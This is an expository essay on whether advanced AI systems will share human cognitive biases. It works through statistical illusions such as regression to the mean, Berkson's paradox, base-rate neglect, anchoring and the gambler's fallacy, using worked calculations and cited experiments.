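# Will advanced AI systems share human cognitive biases, myths and intuitions?

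## What does the claim say, and what is a statistical illusion?

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgment or choice. People misjudge how common things are, see patterns in random events and credit the wrong causes, and different people make much the same errors. Felin and Holweg (2024) put the number of known biases at nearly two hundred. Capable AI systems raise the question of how many of these errors are specific to the human brain and how many would appear in anything that learns from experience.

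The strongest form of the claim that machines will share some human biases, myths and intuitions concerns errors that follow from the structure of the data. A learner sees only part of the world, in some order and through some filter, and that part can be misleading. Any capable learner exposed to such data risks drawing the same false conclusion, whatever the learner is made of, so a powerful AI system could make a human error without ever having seen a person make it. The claim does not cover errors with other causes, such as fatigue or vanity. The errors it does cover are a risk rather than a certainty, because a learner that takes account of how its data came about may avoid them.

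Tremblay (2026) comes close to this position in *Shared Minds*, a review of 363 articles, arguing that human and artificial cognition both rely on statistical processing and approximation, and that both are vulnerable to biases and distortions of memory. But these parallels are weak evidence of a common cause, because a system trained on human writing would probably show many of them even without one.

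### The rival views

The main opposing view is that biases reflect how the human brain is built, so a mind built differently need not have them. In a popular version, which Felin and Holweg describe before offering a contrarian view, people are biased because they can take in and process so little information, whereas computers handle vast amounts quickly. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, makes a more careful argument. Human minds work under three limits: a short life in which to learn, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. AI developers can relax all three. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of uninterrupted talking. Griffiths expects systems without the human limits to lack some human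 traits, and systems that face the same limits to share them.

Griffiths mostly explains human strengths, such as learning quickly and breaking a problem into subgoals. The argument applies fairly well to errors that come from haste or too little data, but poorly to errors that come from skewed data, because the skew remains even in 5,000 years of talk.

Korteling, Brouwer and Toet (2018), in *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias*, also start from the brain. They trace many biases to four principles of neural networks: linking things that occur together, favouring information that fits existing beliefs, holding on to information that should be ignored, and attending to whatever is most prominent. They say the brain evolved to run a body and does statistics with equipment meant for perception and movement. They describe the four principles as inherent to all neural networks, which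 would seem to include artificial ones, even though their evolutionary account sounds like an argument for the opposing view. Their evidence about artificial networks is thin, because the programs they cite, which showed human cultural stereotypes after learning from text, could simply have picked up the stereotypes from that text.

The forum post *Biased AI heuristics* raises a third possibility, that a very capable AI might be full of rules of thumb that are nothing like ours. It describes a hypothetical system that changes its views too fast in response to new information, and more so in some subjects than in others. People understand human biases reasonably well and can reason about an ideal agent that has none, so a system with its own peculiar biases would be harder to predict than a human or an ideal agent.

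*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It on the dangers of very capable AI, gives a reason to take this seriously. In 1996 the chess champion Garry Kasparov was stunned when IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way he thought "extremely human". Deep Blue found the move by searching enormous numbers of positions, without the feel for the board that would have led a person to it. If a machine can make a humanlike move without thinking like a human, it can presumably make humanlike mistakes that way too, and it can also make mistakes that no person would.

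### Biases, intuitions and myths

Calling a judgment biased requires a standard to compare it with, usually probability theory or expected utility (the rule of choosing the option with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability). *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, describes an experiment in which probability theory gives an exact standard. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a belief, implies that the odds of a given sketch describing an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first condition. Participants gave essentially the same estimates in both. They had ignored the base rate,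 which here is the proportion of engineers in the group.

People can disagree about which standard to use. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out that a system may depart from one ideal of good reasoning because it follows another more closely. They also distinguish biased reasoning from inaccurate results and from unequal treatment of groups, the usual meaning of "bias" in phrases like "gender bias". In some settings, a shortcut that breaks the rules of probability can give better answers than a more principled method.

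Some writers define bias partly by its cause. In *What's a Bias?*, Yudkowsky (2006) reserves the term for errors that come from "the shape of our own mental machinery" and excludes errors due to information that is hard to get, limited computing power or learned false beliefs. On that definition, a machine that repeats a human mistake it has read about is not showing a bias. A commenter asked whether the shape of a mind is really distinct from its limited computing power, and the two do seem hard to separate. It seems better to define a cognitive bias as any systematic departure from a stated standard and investigate its cause separately.

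An intuition is a quick judgment, right or wrong, reached without explicit intermediate steps. For example, the chess program Stockfish plays better with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead. A myth is a false or unsupported belief that members of a group share and pass on. One person's misreading of the evidence is an error that becomes a myth only if other people accept it and teach it.

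### Regression to the mean

A statistical illusion is a false conclusion that data suggest because of how someone sampled, selected or ordered them. Any learner that does not model that process can draw it, even if every number is accurate. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example from Canadian data of the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer over the whole country (1.85 against 1.95). This happened because families of both kinds were smaller in Quebec, where 85% of the French-speaking families lived, compared with 6% of the English-speaking ones. Someone who saw only the national figures would get the comparison within each region backwards.

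Regression to the mean is a better test case for the claim, because people misinterpret it in ordinary life and act on the mistake. Kahneman encountered it while telling flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. He recalled the episode in *Les Prix Nobel*, and the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* later reprinted the passage as *Quotation* (2012). An experienced instructor objected that cadets he praised for a clean manoeuvre generally did worse on the next try, while cadets he screamed at generally did better. His observation was probably accurate, but it did not justify his conclusion that screaming works and praise does not.

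A simple model of landings makes the problem clear. Score each landing by how many points it lies above or below the average for all trainees, and suppose that

score = skill + luck,

where a trainee's skill stays the same from one landing to the next and luck starts afresh each time. Let skill and luck vary equally, each with variance V. The variance of the scores is then 2V. Two landings by the same trainee have only skill in common, so their covariance is V, and the correlation between them is V/2V = 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the best straight-line prediction for the next score is half the present one.

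If a landing scores 20 points below average, then on average 10 of those points reflect poor skill and 10 reflect bad luck. The bad luck does not carry over, so the next landing is on average only 10 points below. Likewise, a landing 20 points above average is followed by one about 10 above. This happens regardless of what, if anything, the instructor says. An instructor who shouts after the bad landings and praises the good ones will therefore see an average gain of 10 points after shouting and an average loss of 10 points after praise.

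The illusion can even hide a real effect in the opposite direction. Suppose that praise adds 3 points to the next landing and shouting takes 3 away. The trainee who scored +20 and was praised now averages +13 on the next landing, an apparent loss of 7, while the trainee who scored −20 and was shouted at averages −13, an apparent gain of 7. In this example, the true effects would have to exceed 10 points before the instructor's before-and-after comparison showed that praise helps and shouting hurts.

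The same effect occurs outside flying. Shiffrin and colleagues note that regression to the mean occurs whenever two paired measurements are imperfectly correlated. If the correlation is r and the two measurements are equally spread out, a case that starts at a distance d from the average moves back toward it by (1 − r)d on average. If r were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the landing 20 points below average would improve by only 4 points on average.

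A machine learner given the same records and asked only to forecast the next landing would learn to halve the last score, and would forecast well. The learner, or somebody using it, would make a mistake by treating the improvement after shouting as an effect of the shouting. Shiffrin and colleagues warn that good prediction gives a false impression of causal understanding, and the flight school is a clear example. Testing whether shouting helps requires comparing what follows equally bad landings with and without shouting, preferably with a coin toss deciding which trainees get shouted at. If instructors always shout after bad landings, the records contain no bad landings without shouting, and more records of the same kind will not provide any. A capable learner could still avoid the mistake by modelling the role of luck, or by recognising that its data cannot settle the question.

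Kahneman and Tversky leave some room for both sides of the larger dispute. In his recollection, Kahneman stresses the world that people learn from. Because we reward good performance and punish bad, he writes, we are "statistically punished for rewarding others". He had each participant toss two coins at a target behind their back, without feedback, and those who did best on the first toss mostly did worse on the second. He doubted that the demonstration could undo a "lifelong exposure to a perverse contingency". In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the person judging. They argue that people expect an outcome to be as extreme as the evidence it follows from, and do not sort their experiences in a way that would reveal regression to the mean. Everyone meets regression in exam results and in the heights of fathers and sons, but very few discover it unaided. A machine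 that stored every pair of scores could find the pattern much more easily. So the data encourage the error, but the human way of judging probably explains a good part of why people keep making it.

### Three sources of a machine's errors

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, add a complication because they learn mostly from what people wrote. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. This training favours accurately predicting what people write, including their mistakes, so where writers usually get something wrong, the best prediction is the wrong answer.

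In instruction tuning, which follows pretraining, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good answers, and often then on human or automated ratings, so that it produces highly rated kinds of answer more often. This can remove an error left from pretraining, or add a new one if raters prefer answers that contain it.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Developers often train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. Writing out the reasoning gives the model a chance to correct a bad first guess, although it may also keep that guess through to its answer.

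An error in a finished system can therefore be copied from human-made data. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* reports a likely example. Blakeley McShane and two colleagues found that AI models misread "statistical significance" much as human researchers do. Scientists conventionally attach this label to results on one side of a numerical cutoff. McShane had expected the models to misread it because they learn from human text and people make the mistake constantly. That explanation is plausible, but a match between human and machine errors is not enough to establish it.

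The error may instead arise independently, from the structure of the data, the training objective or the system's limits. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes a possible example, in which networks early in training lean towards the overall statistics of the correct answers, roughly the best single response one could give without looking at the question. People and animals also show response biases that are strongest early in learning. Limits on computing can have similar effects. *Noise in Cognition* attributes anchoring (being pulled towards a starting value) to a mind that draws only a few samples of the possibilities.

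However, independent errors need not resemble ours. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) discusses networks that do very well on medical images from one hospital but fail on images from another, because they have learned a shortcut that works only at the first. The paper suggests that people probably take shortcuts too, but different ones.

The third source of error is later tuning. Experimenters can separate it from the other two by changing one part of the system's history at a time. The table shows how each change should affect an error that has a single source.

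| Change | Copied error | Error from the structure of the data | Error from later tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train without human-made data | Disappears | Remains | Disappears, if the tuning relied on people |
| Remove the misleading structure from the data | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Skip or alter the tuning | Remains | Remains | Disappears or changes |

For the flight school, the first test would train a learner on simulated landings and ask it which kind of feedback works. The second would assign praise or blame to each simulated trainee by coin flip. Both tests are easy in a simulation but nearly impossible with internet text, because nobody can cleanly remove a widespread human error from it. A positive result in simulation would show that a system can acquire the error independently, but a particular chatbot might still have copied it. The people who write the simulation may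 also build the error in without noticing, for example by scoring feedback on the improvement that follows it. The tuning test also has a weakness, since an error that appears only after tuning may come from a tendency that pretraining created and tuning merely brought out. To test for errors that come from limited computing, researchers would instead give the same system more of it.

Researchers can also compare a machine's biases with people's by making an irrelevant change to a question and computing a signed bias score. The score is positive if the machine's answer moves in the same direction as people's answers and negative if it moves in the opposite direction. A negative score is evidence against simple copying, but a positive score could result from either copying or a shared statistical cause.

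The conditions that make the error grow or shrink are usually more informative. A copied error should be strongest in the familiar wording of a well-known puzzle and weaker in an unfamiliar version. An error caused by regression to the mean should grow with the share of the variance in scores that comes from luck. If luck accounts for half the variance in landings, a naive learner would credit shouting with a 10-point gain after a landing 20 points below average. If luck accounts for a fifth, the learner would credit it with a 4-point gain. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a system that was repeating what people write about discipline.

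## Which systematic errors survive more data and more computing power?

It helps to sort errors by what would remove them, and a simple result about neural networks shows how to do it. Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, consider a network that meets the same situation many times. Each time it receives a 1 if some event happened and a 0 if it did not, and training adjusts it to make its total squared error as small as possible. If the outcomes are y₁, y₂, …, y_N and the network's output is o, the error is smallest when

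(o − y₁) + (o − y₂) + … + (o − y_N) = 0,

which makes o the average of the outcomes, or in other words the proportion of times the event happened. As N grows, that proportion approaches the true probability. The network can therefore learn probabilities without anyone showing it one.

The proof requires many examples of each situation. If a network is trained on only four tosses of a fair coin, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all four land the same way, and the network would then predict that result for the next toss with certainty. More data reduces errors of this kind.

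The proof also assumes that training minimises the error. If the network is too small to represent the right answers, or training stops too early, the result is only an approximation. More computing power reduces that error, whether it is used for a bigger network, longer training or more steps per answer.

Finally, the examples have to come from the population that the question is about. If they were filtered before reaching the network, it learns the probabilities for the filtered population, and more examples only make those estimates more precise without correcting them for the population in question.

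| Cause of the error | What shrinks it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Few observations | More data | More computing |
| Approximate calculation | More computing | More data of the same kind |
| Selection or confounding | A model of how the data arose, or an experiment | Any amount of passive data and computing |

Many real errors have more than one source. For example, a larger network trained on few examples can reproduce chance patterns in the sample that a smaller one would have missed, so extra computing power sometimes replaces an approximation error with a small-sample error.

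### When the best estimate is biased

A better learner cannot simply avoid small-sample errors, because the best estimate from limited data is often a biased one. Suppose that students' true levels in some subject have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 50 and variance 25. One test measures a student's level with random noise, also of variance 25, and the student scores 60. The estimate that minimises the expected squared error is

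estimate = m + [v / (v + s)] × (x − m),

where m is the prior mean, v the prior variance, s the noise variance and x the score. Here that gives 50 + (25/50) × 10 = 55. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior mean shrinkage. It is the same arithmetic as the forecast that halves a trainee pilot's last score.

Suppose the student's true level is 60. Over many such tests, the scores would average 60 but the estimates would average 55. An experimenter who knew the true level would see a consistent five-point error towards the middle and could reasonably call it a bias. But among all students who score 60, the average true level is 55, so an estimate of 55 is correct on average for them.

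The bias-variance decomposition shows what the learner gains:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

The derivation splits each error into the distance from the estimate to its own average and the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring their sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the first distance does. The raw score has no bias and a variance of 25, so its average squared error is 25 for every student. Shrinkage halves the noise, which cuts the variance to a quarter of that, or 6.25. For a student whose true level is 50, the shrunken estimate has no bias, so its average squared error is 6.25. For a student at 60, the squared bias adds 25, giving 31.25, which is worse than the raw score. Averaged over all students, the squared bias is 6.25 and the total is 12.5, half that of the raw score. Shrinkage gives a smaller average squared error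 for the about 92% of students whose true level is between about 41 and 59, and a larger one for the rest.

More computing power doesn't reduce this bias, because 55 is already the exact solution, but more tests do. With n tests, the weight on the average score becomes n/(n + 1), so the bias for the student at 60 falls from 5 points with one test to 1 point with nine tests and 0.1 with 99. A very powerful AI system with only one test score would be right to answer 55, and so would a person. This is about the clearest case of an error that humans and machines should share without any copying. However, the answer depends on a suitable prior. In a school where the mean is 70 and the variances are the same, the best estimate from a score of 60 would be 65, and a system that still assumed a mean of 50 would be ten points too low.

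### Errors that more data confirm

Selection can create a correlation between two unrelated things, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Suppose 400 people apply to a college. Half are good at maths and half are good at music, and the two talents are independent, so 100 applicants have both, 100 have only maths, 100 have only music and 100 have neither. The college admits everyone who has at least one talent.

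Half of the 200 admitted students who are good at maths are also good at music. All of the 100 who are not good at maths are good at music, because the college would otherwise have rejected them. The two talents therefore have a correlation of −0.5 among the students, although they are uncorrelated among applicants. Someone who knew only the students could easily conclude that being good at maths makes people worse at music.

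Data from a thousand times as many students would give the same two probabilities with less uncertainty. A network of the kind Kharratzadeh and Shultz describe would converge on 1/2 and 1 and make excellent predictions about students at the college. But it would give wrong answers about applicants, and about whether giving up maths would make a person more musical.

Knowing the admission rule helps, but the learner also needs to know how many applicants the college rejected, which it cannot work out from any number of student records. If the college rejected nobody, the trade-off would be real. If it rejected 300 people, only a quarter of the applicants without maths would be good at music, and the talents would go together. The college actually rejected 100. With that number, the learner can work out that half of the 200 applicants without maths were good at music, the same proportion as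 among those with maths.

Confounding is a similar problem, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Imagine a drug that does nothing. Half of the patients are severely ill, and 40% of them recover, compared with 80% of the mildly ill. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones. As a result, 48% of patients who take the drug recover, compared with 72% of those who do not, so a useless drug looks harmful. Comparing equally ill patients corrects the error if the records include severity. Otherwise, an experiment can correct it. If a coin toss decided who got the drug, about 60% of each group would recover.

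### Learned inference and base-rate neglect

People depart from Bayes' rule in opposite directions. In some studies they give too little weight to base rates, as they did with Tversky and Kahneman's engineers and lawyers, a mistake called base-rate neglect. In others they give too little weight to the evidence. To explain both errors, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose in *A theory of learning to infer* that people learn how to draw inferences by answering the questions they usually face, and that limited capacity makes them good at common questions and worse at rare ones.

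There is a practical reason to learn inference instead of calculating each answer from scratch. A patient who may have any combination of 30 conditions presents a doctor with more than a billion possibilities, and applying Bayes' rule exactly means adding up over all of them. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, a dissertation that includes this work, models the alternative with a small neural network. Its inputs are the base rate, the reliability of the evidence and the evidence itself, and its output is a probability. Training looks for the network settings φ that minimise

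the average, over the questions that come up, of D(Q_φ, P),

where P is the correct Bayesian answer, Q_φ is the network's answer and D measures the gap between them. Frequent questions count for more in this average, so a network with little capacity ends up serving them at the expense of rare ones.

A medical test shows how this can go wrong. The test detects 90% of the people who have a disease and gives a false positive for 9% of those who do not. A positive result is therefore ten times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by ten. If half of the patients are sick, the odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. If 1% are sick, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. A network that trains only on a clinic where half of the patients are sick can answer 91% to every positive result and give the right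 probability each time. It doesn't need to learn to use its base-rate input, because the base rate never changes during training. If someone then uses the network to screen the general population, where 1% are sick, it will still answer about 91%, roughly ten times too high.

Dasgupta tested whether limited capacity caused the network's errors by varying the number of hidden units, the internal elements between input and output. A network with two hidden units, trained on the questions from 15 earlier experiments, underweighted the evidence as the human participants had, especially when the samples were larger or the evidence was stronger. It also underweighted base rates. With eight hidden units, the network followed Bayes' rule almost exactly, and most of the base-rate neglect disappeared. In these simulations, then, base-rate neglect was mainly an approximation error that more capacity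 removes.

More capacity would probably not help the clinic network, however, because nothing in its training shows what to do with a base rate of 1%. It needs examples with other base rates, or a way to work through Bayes' rule for each new question. Dasgupta makes a similar point with a well-known taxi problem. In one version, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 8 times in 10 says that a cab in an accident was green. Bayes' rule puts the probability that it was green at about 41%. People often neglect the base rate when each participant sees only one, and one study found that they neglect it less when they see two. A network trained on only one base rate ignored it completely, while a network trained on both 85% and 15% gave it some weight. Dasgupta acknowledges that training a network only on these questions is an extreme assumption made for illustration.

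A new experiment with 201 people tested the theory more directly. Participants saw a wheel of fortune that selected one of two urns, then saw a ball from that urn and judged which urn it had come from. For the first 80 trials, one group had wheels that strongly favoured one urn and urns with nearly the same contents, so the base rate was the useful information. The other group had nearly even wheels and very different urns, so the ball's colour was more useful. Both groups then answered the same kinds of test question. The table shows the weight they gave to each source, where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule requires.

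| Training | People: base rate | People: evidence | Network: base rate | Network: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate more informative | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Evidence more informative | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

People shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but much less than the network did. One likely reason is that they had years of experience with other questions, while the network had only its training. The experiment supports the idea that the mix of past questions affects which information people neglect, but it is weaker evidence that this mix explains most base-rate neglect outside the laboratory.

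### Noise in memory

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer a different explanation for several errors in judging probabilities. They suppose that people estimate how likely something is by counting the remembered episodes in which it happened. This procedure is sound, but each time a person checks an episode there is a small probability d of misreading it, so that a "yes" becomes a "no" or the reverse. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

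P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

If each episode has a 10% chance of being misread (d = 0.1), a true probability of 5% produces an average estimate of 14%, and a true probability of 95% produces 86%. Only a true probability of 50% is estimated correctly on average. When an event is rare, there are many more "no" episodes that can be misread as "yes" than the reverse, so equal error rates in both directions raise the average estimate. More memories reduce the scatter of the estimates but leave the average at 14%. Checking each episode three times and taking the majority reading would cut the effective error rate from 10% to 2.8%, provided that the misreadings were independent.

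The same formula explains why people's probability estimates for the parts of an event often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. For n mutually exclusive events, the excess averages (n − 1)d, which is 30 percentage points for four events with d = 0.1. When two mutually exclusive events cover every possibility, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 100% on average, as researchers have found with people.

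Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. In the most famous example, more than 80% of participants in some tests thought that Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. If the true probabilities are close together, random errors will sometimes put the estimates in the wrong order. But in this simple model that can happen at most half the time, so noise cannot explain a rate above 80%. Costello and Watts argue that features of the Linda problem inflate the error rate, and they cite more controlled experiments in which it is generally around 50% or lower.

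Computers read stored records almost without error, so an AI system need not share a bias that comes from faulty recall. But Costello and Watts treat faulty recall as only one possible source of noise, and another source could have a similar effect in an AI system.

### Anchoring and the cost of time

A third account concerns anchoring on a starting value. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, model estimation as a series of small adjustments. As *Pause before action* (2025) summarises it, the mind considers a small change to its current estimate, and is more likely to accept the change the more probable the new value is relative to the old one. With enough steps, the influence of the starting value fades. But each step takes time, and Lieder and colleagues find that it may be best to stop while the estimate still leans towards its starting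 point.

In a simplified version of this trade-off, a first guess is 100 units off and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. If a step is worth the time only when it removes at least two units of error, it makes sense to stop after 16 steps, with the estimate still about 18.5 units off. If each step takes half the time, removing one unit is enough to justify it, so it makes sense to take 22 steps, which leaves an error of about 10 units. The bias results from stopping early, so it should shrink as computing power grows. A fast machine might still show it on problems hard enough that it has to limit its steps.

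The starting point also affects which bias appears. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) describes a related model in which stopping early produces anchoring if the process starts from a value somebody else supplied. If the process starts from the learner's own previous belief, the learner tends to repeat its last prediction.

Lieder (2020) concludes from this work that anchoring and the availability bias (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) reflect the rational use of limited time and resources, and so do not show that people are fundamentally irrational. The final estimate is still wrong in a predictable direction, so it is still a bias when judged by accuracy.

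### Can such accounts explain any bias?

Critics object that accounts like these can fit almost any bias after the fact. Costello and Watts quote a complaint by Bowers and Davis that Bayesian models have so many adjustable parts that they can "account for almost any pattern of results". The same objection applies to explanations based on resource limits when a theorist can choose the prior, the penalty for time spent and the number of samples after seeing the data. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* (2026) attributes anchoring and confirmation bias to excessive weight on prior beliefs, and base-rate neglect to excessive weight on the evidence, so its framework can accommodate errors in either direction. It limits this flexibility somewhat by linking each direction to particular kinds of task.

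The objection is strong for the tendency to avoid extreme probabilities. Dasgupta describes a theory by Zhu and colleagues in which the mind draws a few mental samples and corrects the result towards a prior guess. Suppose somebody draws eight samples and, to avoid overconfidence, adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the count. The average estimate is (8P + 1)/10, or 0.8P + 0.1. Costello and Watts's formula with d = 0.1 gives the same expression. A careful reasoner with eight samples and a person who misreads a tenth of their memories would therefore give the same average answers to every question. The scatter of their answers should differ, however, peaking at a probability of one half in the sampling theory and staying the same at every probability in the simple noise model. Dasgupta reports that human data show the peak, which favours sampling over the noise model, but also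 that a small network with no randomness in its answers reproduces it.

The best reply to the objection is to make predictions that could fail. Costello and Watts derive one from a rule of probability theory, that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero for any two events. In their model, people's individual estimates are biased, but the biases cancel in this sum, so it should still average zero. In their experiments the averages were very close to zero. They argue that there would be no reason to expect this cancellation if people used mental shortcuts that ignore probability theory. The cancellation doesn't establish that noise is the cause, though, because the eight-sample reasoner's biases would also cancel.

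Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested anchoring by varying the penalties for taking time and for making errors. In two experiments, participants adjusted less from the starting value when time was penalised more heavily, and more when errors were, whether they had come up with that value themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. In the urn experiment, Dasgupta also varied the supposed cause and found an effect in the predicted direction. Dasgupta notes that the theory's key predictions can be made without fitting any parameters to human results.

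These replies support the specific predictions that researchers tested, but they do not make every explanation based on optimal use of limited resources credible. The objection is easier to answer for artificial systems, because researchers can set the capacity, the number of samples and the mix of training questions instead of inferring them from behaviour. Dasgupta ran such a test by increasing the number of hidden units from two to eight.

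## Why might a learner that sees only fair coin flips expect alternation?

Coin flips are a clean test of the idea that data can mislead a learner, because nobody filters the flips, no hidden third factor affects them, and the probability of heads on the next flip is always one half. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random process corrects itself, so that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. At the Monte Carlo casino in 1913, a roulette wheel landed on black 26 times in a row, and after about 15 of those spins people began betting heavily on red.

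People show a related alternation bias when they try to produce random sequences. A fair coin switches between heads and tails on half of its flips. *Latent structure in random sequences drives neural learning toward a rational bias* (Sun, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2015) cites a review which found that sequences matching people's idea of randomness switch 58% to 63% of the time. The traditional explanation is that people expect even a short sequence to look typical of the process behind it. But repetition and alternation do differ in some respects even in fair coin flips, and a learner might pick up on those differences.

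### Waiting for heads-heads and heads-tails

Any two consecutive flips of a fair coin have a 1 in 4 chance of being heads-tails (HT) and the same chance of being heads-heads (HH). But HT takes four flips on average to appear for the first time, while HH takes six.

The figure for HT is easy to derive. The first head takes two flips on average, and the first tail after it takes two more. Extra heads in between do no harm, because the latest head can still begin an HT. For HH, let x be the average number of flips needed from the start, and y the number still needed just after a head. Then

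x = 1 + ½x + ½y

y = 1 + ½x.

From the start, a tail leaves the person at the start, and a head moves them one step closer to two heads in a row. Just after a head, another head completes the pair, but a tail sends them back to the start. The expected number of further flips needed is x = 6 from the start and y = 4 just after a head.

Sun and Wang (2018) illustrate this with a game in *Learning Temporal Structures of Random Patterns*. Alice and Bob each flip their own coin, and both get a head on the first flip. Alice is waiting for HT and needs two more flips on average, while Bob is waiting for HH and needs four. If they watch the same coin instead, neither has an advantage, because the next flip is equally likely to complete either pattern and end the game.

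In the long run, HH and HT each occur once every four flips on average, but HHs come in bunches because they can overlap, as in HHH, while HTs cannot. Short gaps within a bunch make up for long waits between bunches. The gaps between successive HHs therefore have a variance of 20, compared with 4 for HT.

The difference in waiting time grows quickly with the length of the run. Sun and Wang derive a formula for these waits in *Generating Functions in Neural Learning of Sequential Structures*. By this formula, somebody who has just seen three heads in a row will wait 16 flips on average for a run of four, but only two for a tail. The 16 is the average of two equally likely cases. Either the next flip is heads and completes the run, or it is tails and forces a fresh start, which brings the total to 31 flips on average. A gambler who kept records of such waits could truthfully say that runs are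 slow to grow, but would be wrong to apply this to the next flip, which is still heads half the time.

### Short stretches of experience

Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, proposed that people meet random sequences in short stretches, because attention and short-term memory are limited. In a short stretch, an alternating pattern is more likely to appear at least once. Three flips can come out in eight ways:

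HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT, THH, THT, TTH, TTT.

Four of the eight possible sequences of three flips contain HT (HHT, HTH, HTT and THT), but only three contain HH (HHH, HHT and THH). Both patterns occur four times in total, because HHH contains HH twice. So a person who remembers only whether a pattern appeared in each sequence, not how many times, will find HT more common.

With longer patterns, the effect persists over longer sequences. In 20 flips, three heads followed by a tail appear at least once in about 75% of sequences, while four heads in a row appear in about 48%. With enough flips, both patterns become almost certain to appear, so a learner with a long memory would lose this source of bias even if it recorded only whether each pattern had appeared, not how often.

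*Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?* (2017) tested the idea in people. Everyone saw the same 200 random outcomes, but different groups saw them in chunks of 100, 10 or 5. Before and after seeing the outcomes, participants produced random sequences and judged how random other sequences were. The paper reports systematic differences between the groups afterwards, as the account predicts. This is fairly good evidence that how people encounter random sequences affects their ideas of randomness, but it does not show that short stretches are the main cause of the bias.

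### Streak selection and the hot hand

Miller and Sanjurjo discovered a subtler effect that can mislead even someone who counts every occurrence. It arises when someone takes many sequences of three flips, calculates for each sequence the share of flips following a head that are also heads, and then averages those shares.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
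| HHH | H, H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| THT | T | 0 |

TTH and TTT drop out because no flip follows a head in them. The average over the other six is

(1 + ½ + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/6 = 5/12,

or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. The average gives every sequence the same weight, so the two heads that follow heads in HHH count for no more than the single tail in HTH. Pooling the flips removes the problem, since four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads.

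A learner that averaged in this way would conclude that the coin switches after a head 58% of the time. This matches the human figure only by coincidence, because the example uses three flips. Millions more three-flip sequences would bring the average share of heads after a head closer to 5/12, not 1/2. Longer sequences reduce the bias, but slowly for long streaks. With 100 flips, the average share of heads after three heads in a row is still about 46%.

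This changed a dispute about basketball. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared players' success after runs of hits with their success after runs of misses. They found little difference and concluded that the "hot hand", a player's tendency to keep scoring after a run of hits, was an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo pointed out that, on this measure, a player with no hot hand should appear to shoot worse after a run of hits. Finding little difference was therefore evidence that the hot hand exists. When they corrected for the effect, the 1985 shooting data supported the hot hand, though fans may still exaggerate its size.

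The episode shows that capable learners can fall for a statistical illusion. The data were accurate, but experts on errors in data interpretation misread them, and nobody noticed for about thirty years.

### A network trained on coin flips

Sun and colleagues tested whether a neural network would develop an alternation bias from coin flips alone. They modelled the network on how the brain's cortex combines information over time. It received one flip at a time, and a layer of 100 units tried to predict the next flip from a record of earlier ones. The researchers trained it on sequences of 10,000 flips, although most of the learning took only a few hundred, and then tested it on 1,000 more. They didn't tell it which patterns to look for or show it any sequences made by people.

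After training, the researchers sorted the units by the pairs of flips that activated them. Some responded to repetitions (HH or TT) and others to alternations (HT or TH). With a fair coin, there were about 0.7 repetition detectors for every alternation detector. Sun and colleagues converted this ratio into a "subjective probability of alternation":

1/(1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.59.

This falls within the human range. They also found that a simple formula based on timing roughly reproduces the ratio. The formula adds the average gap between occurrences to the waiting time, which gives 4 + 4 = 8 for an alternation and 4 + 6 = 10 for a repetition, and then squares the ratio of the two sums: (8/10)² = 0.64. When they trained the network on sequences that switched less often, the two kinds of detector became equally numerous at a switching rate of 3/7, where the two sums are also equal. This supports their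 view that the network is sensitive to waiting times.

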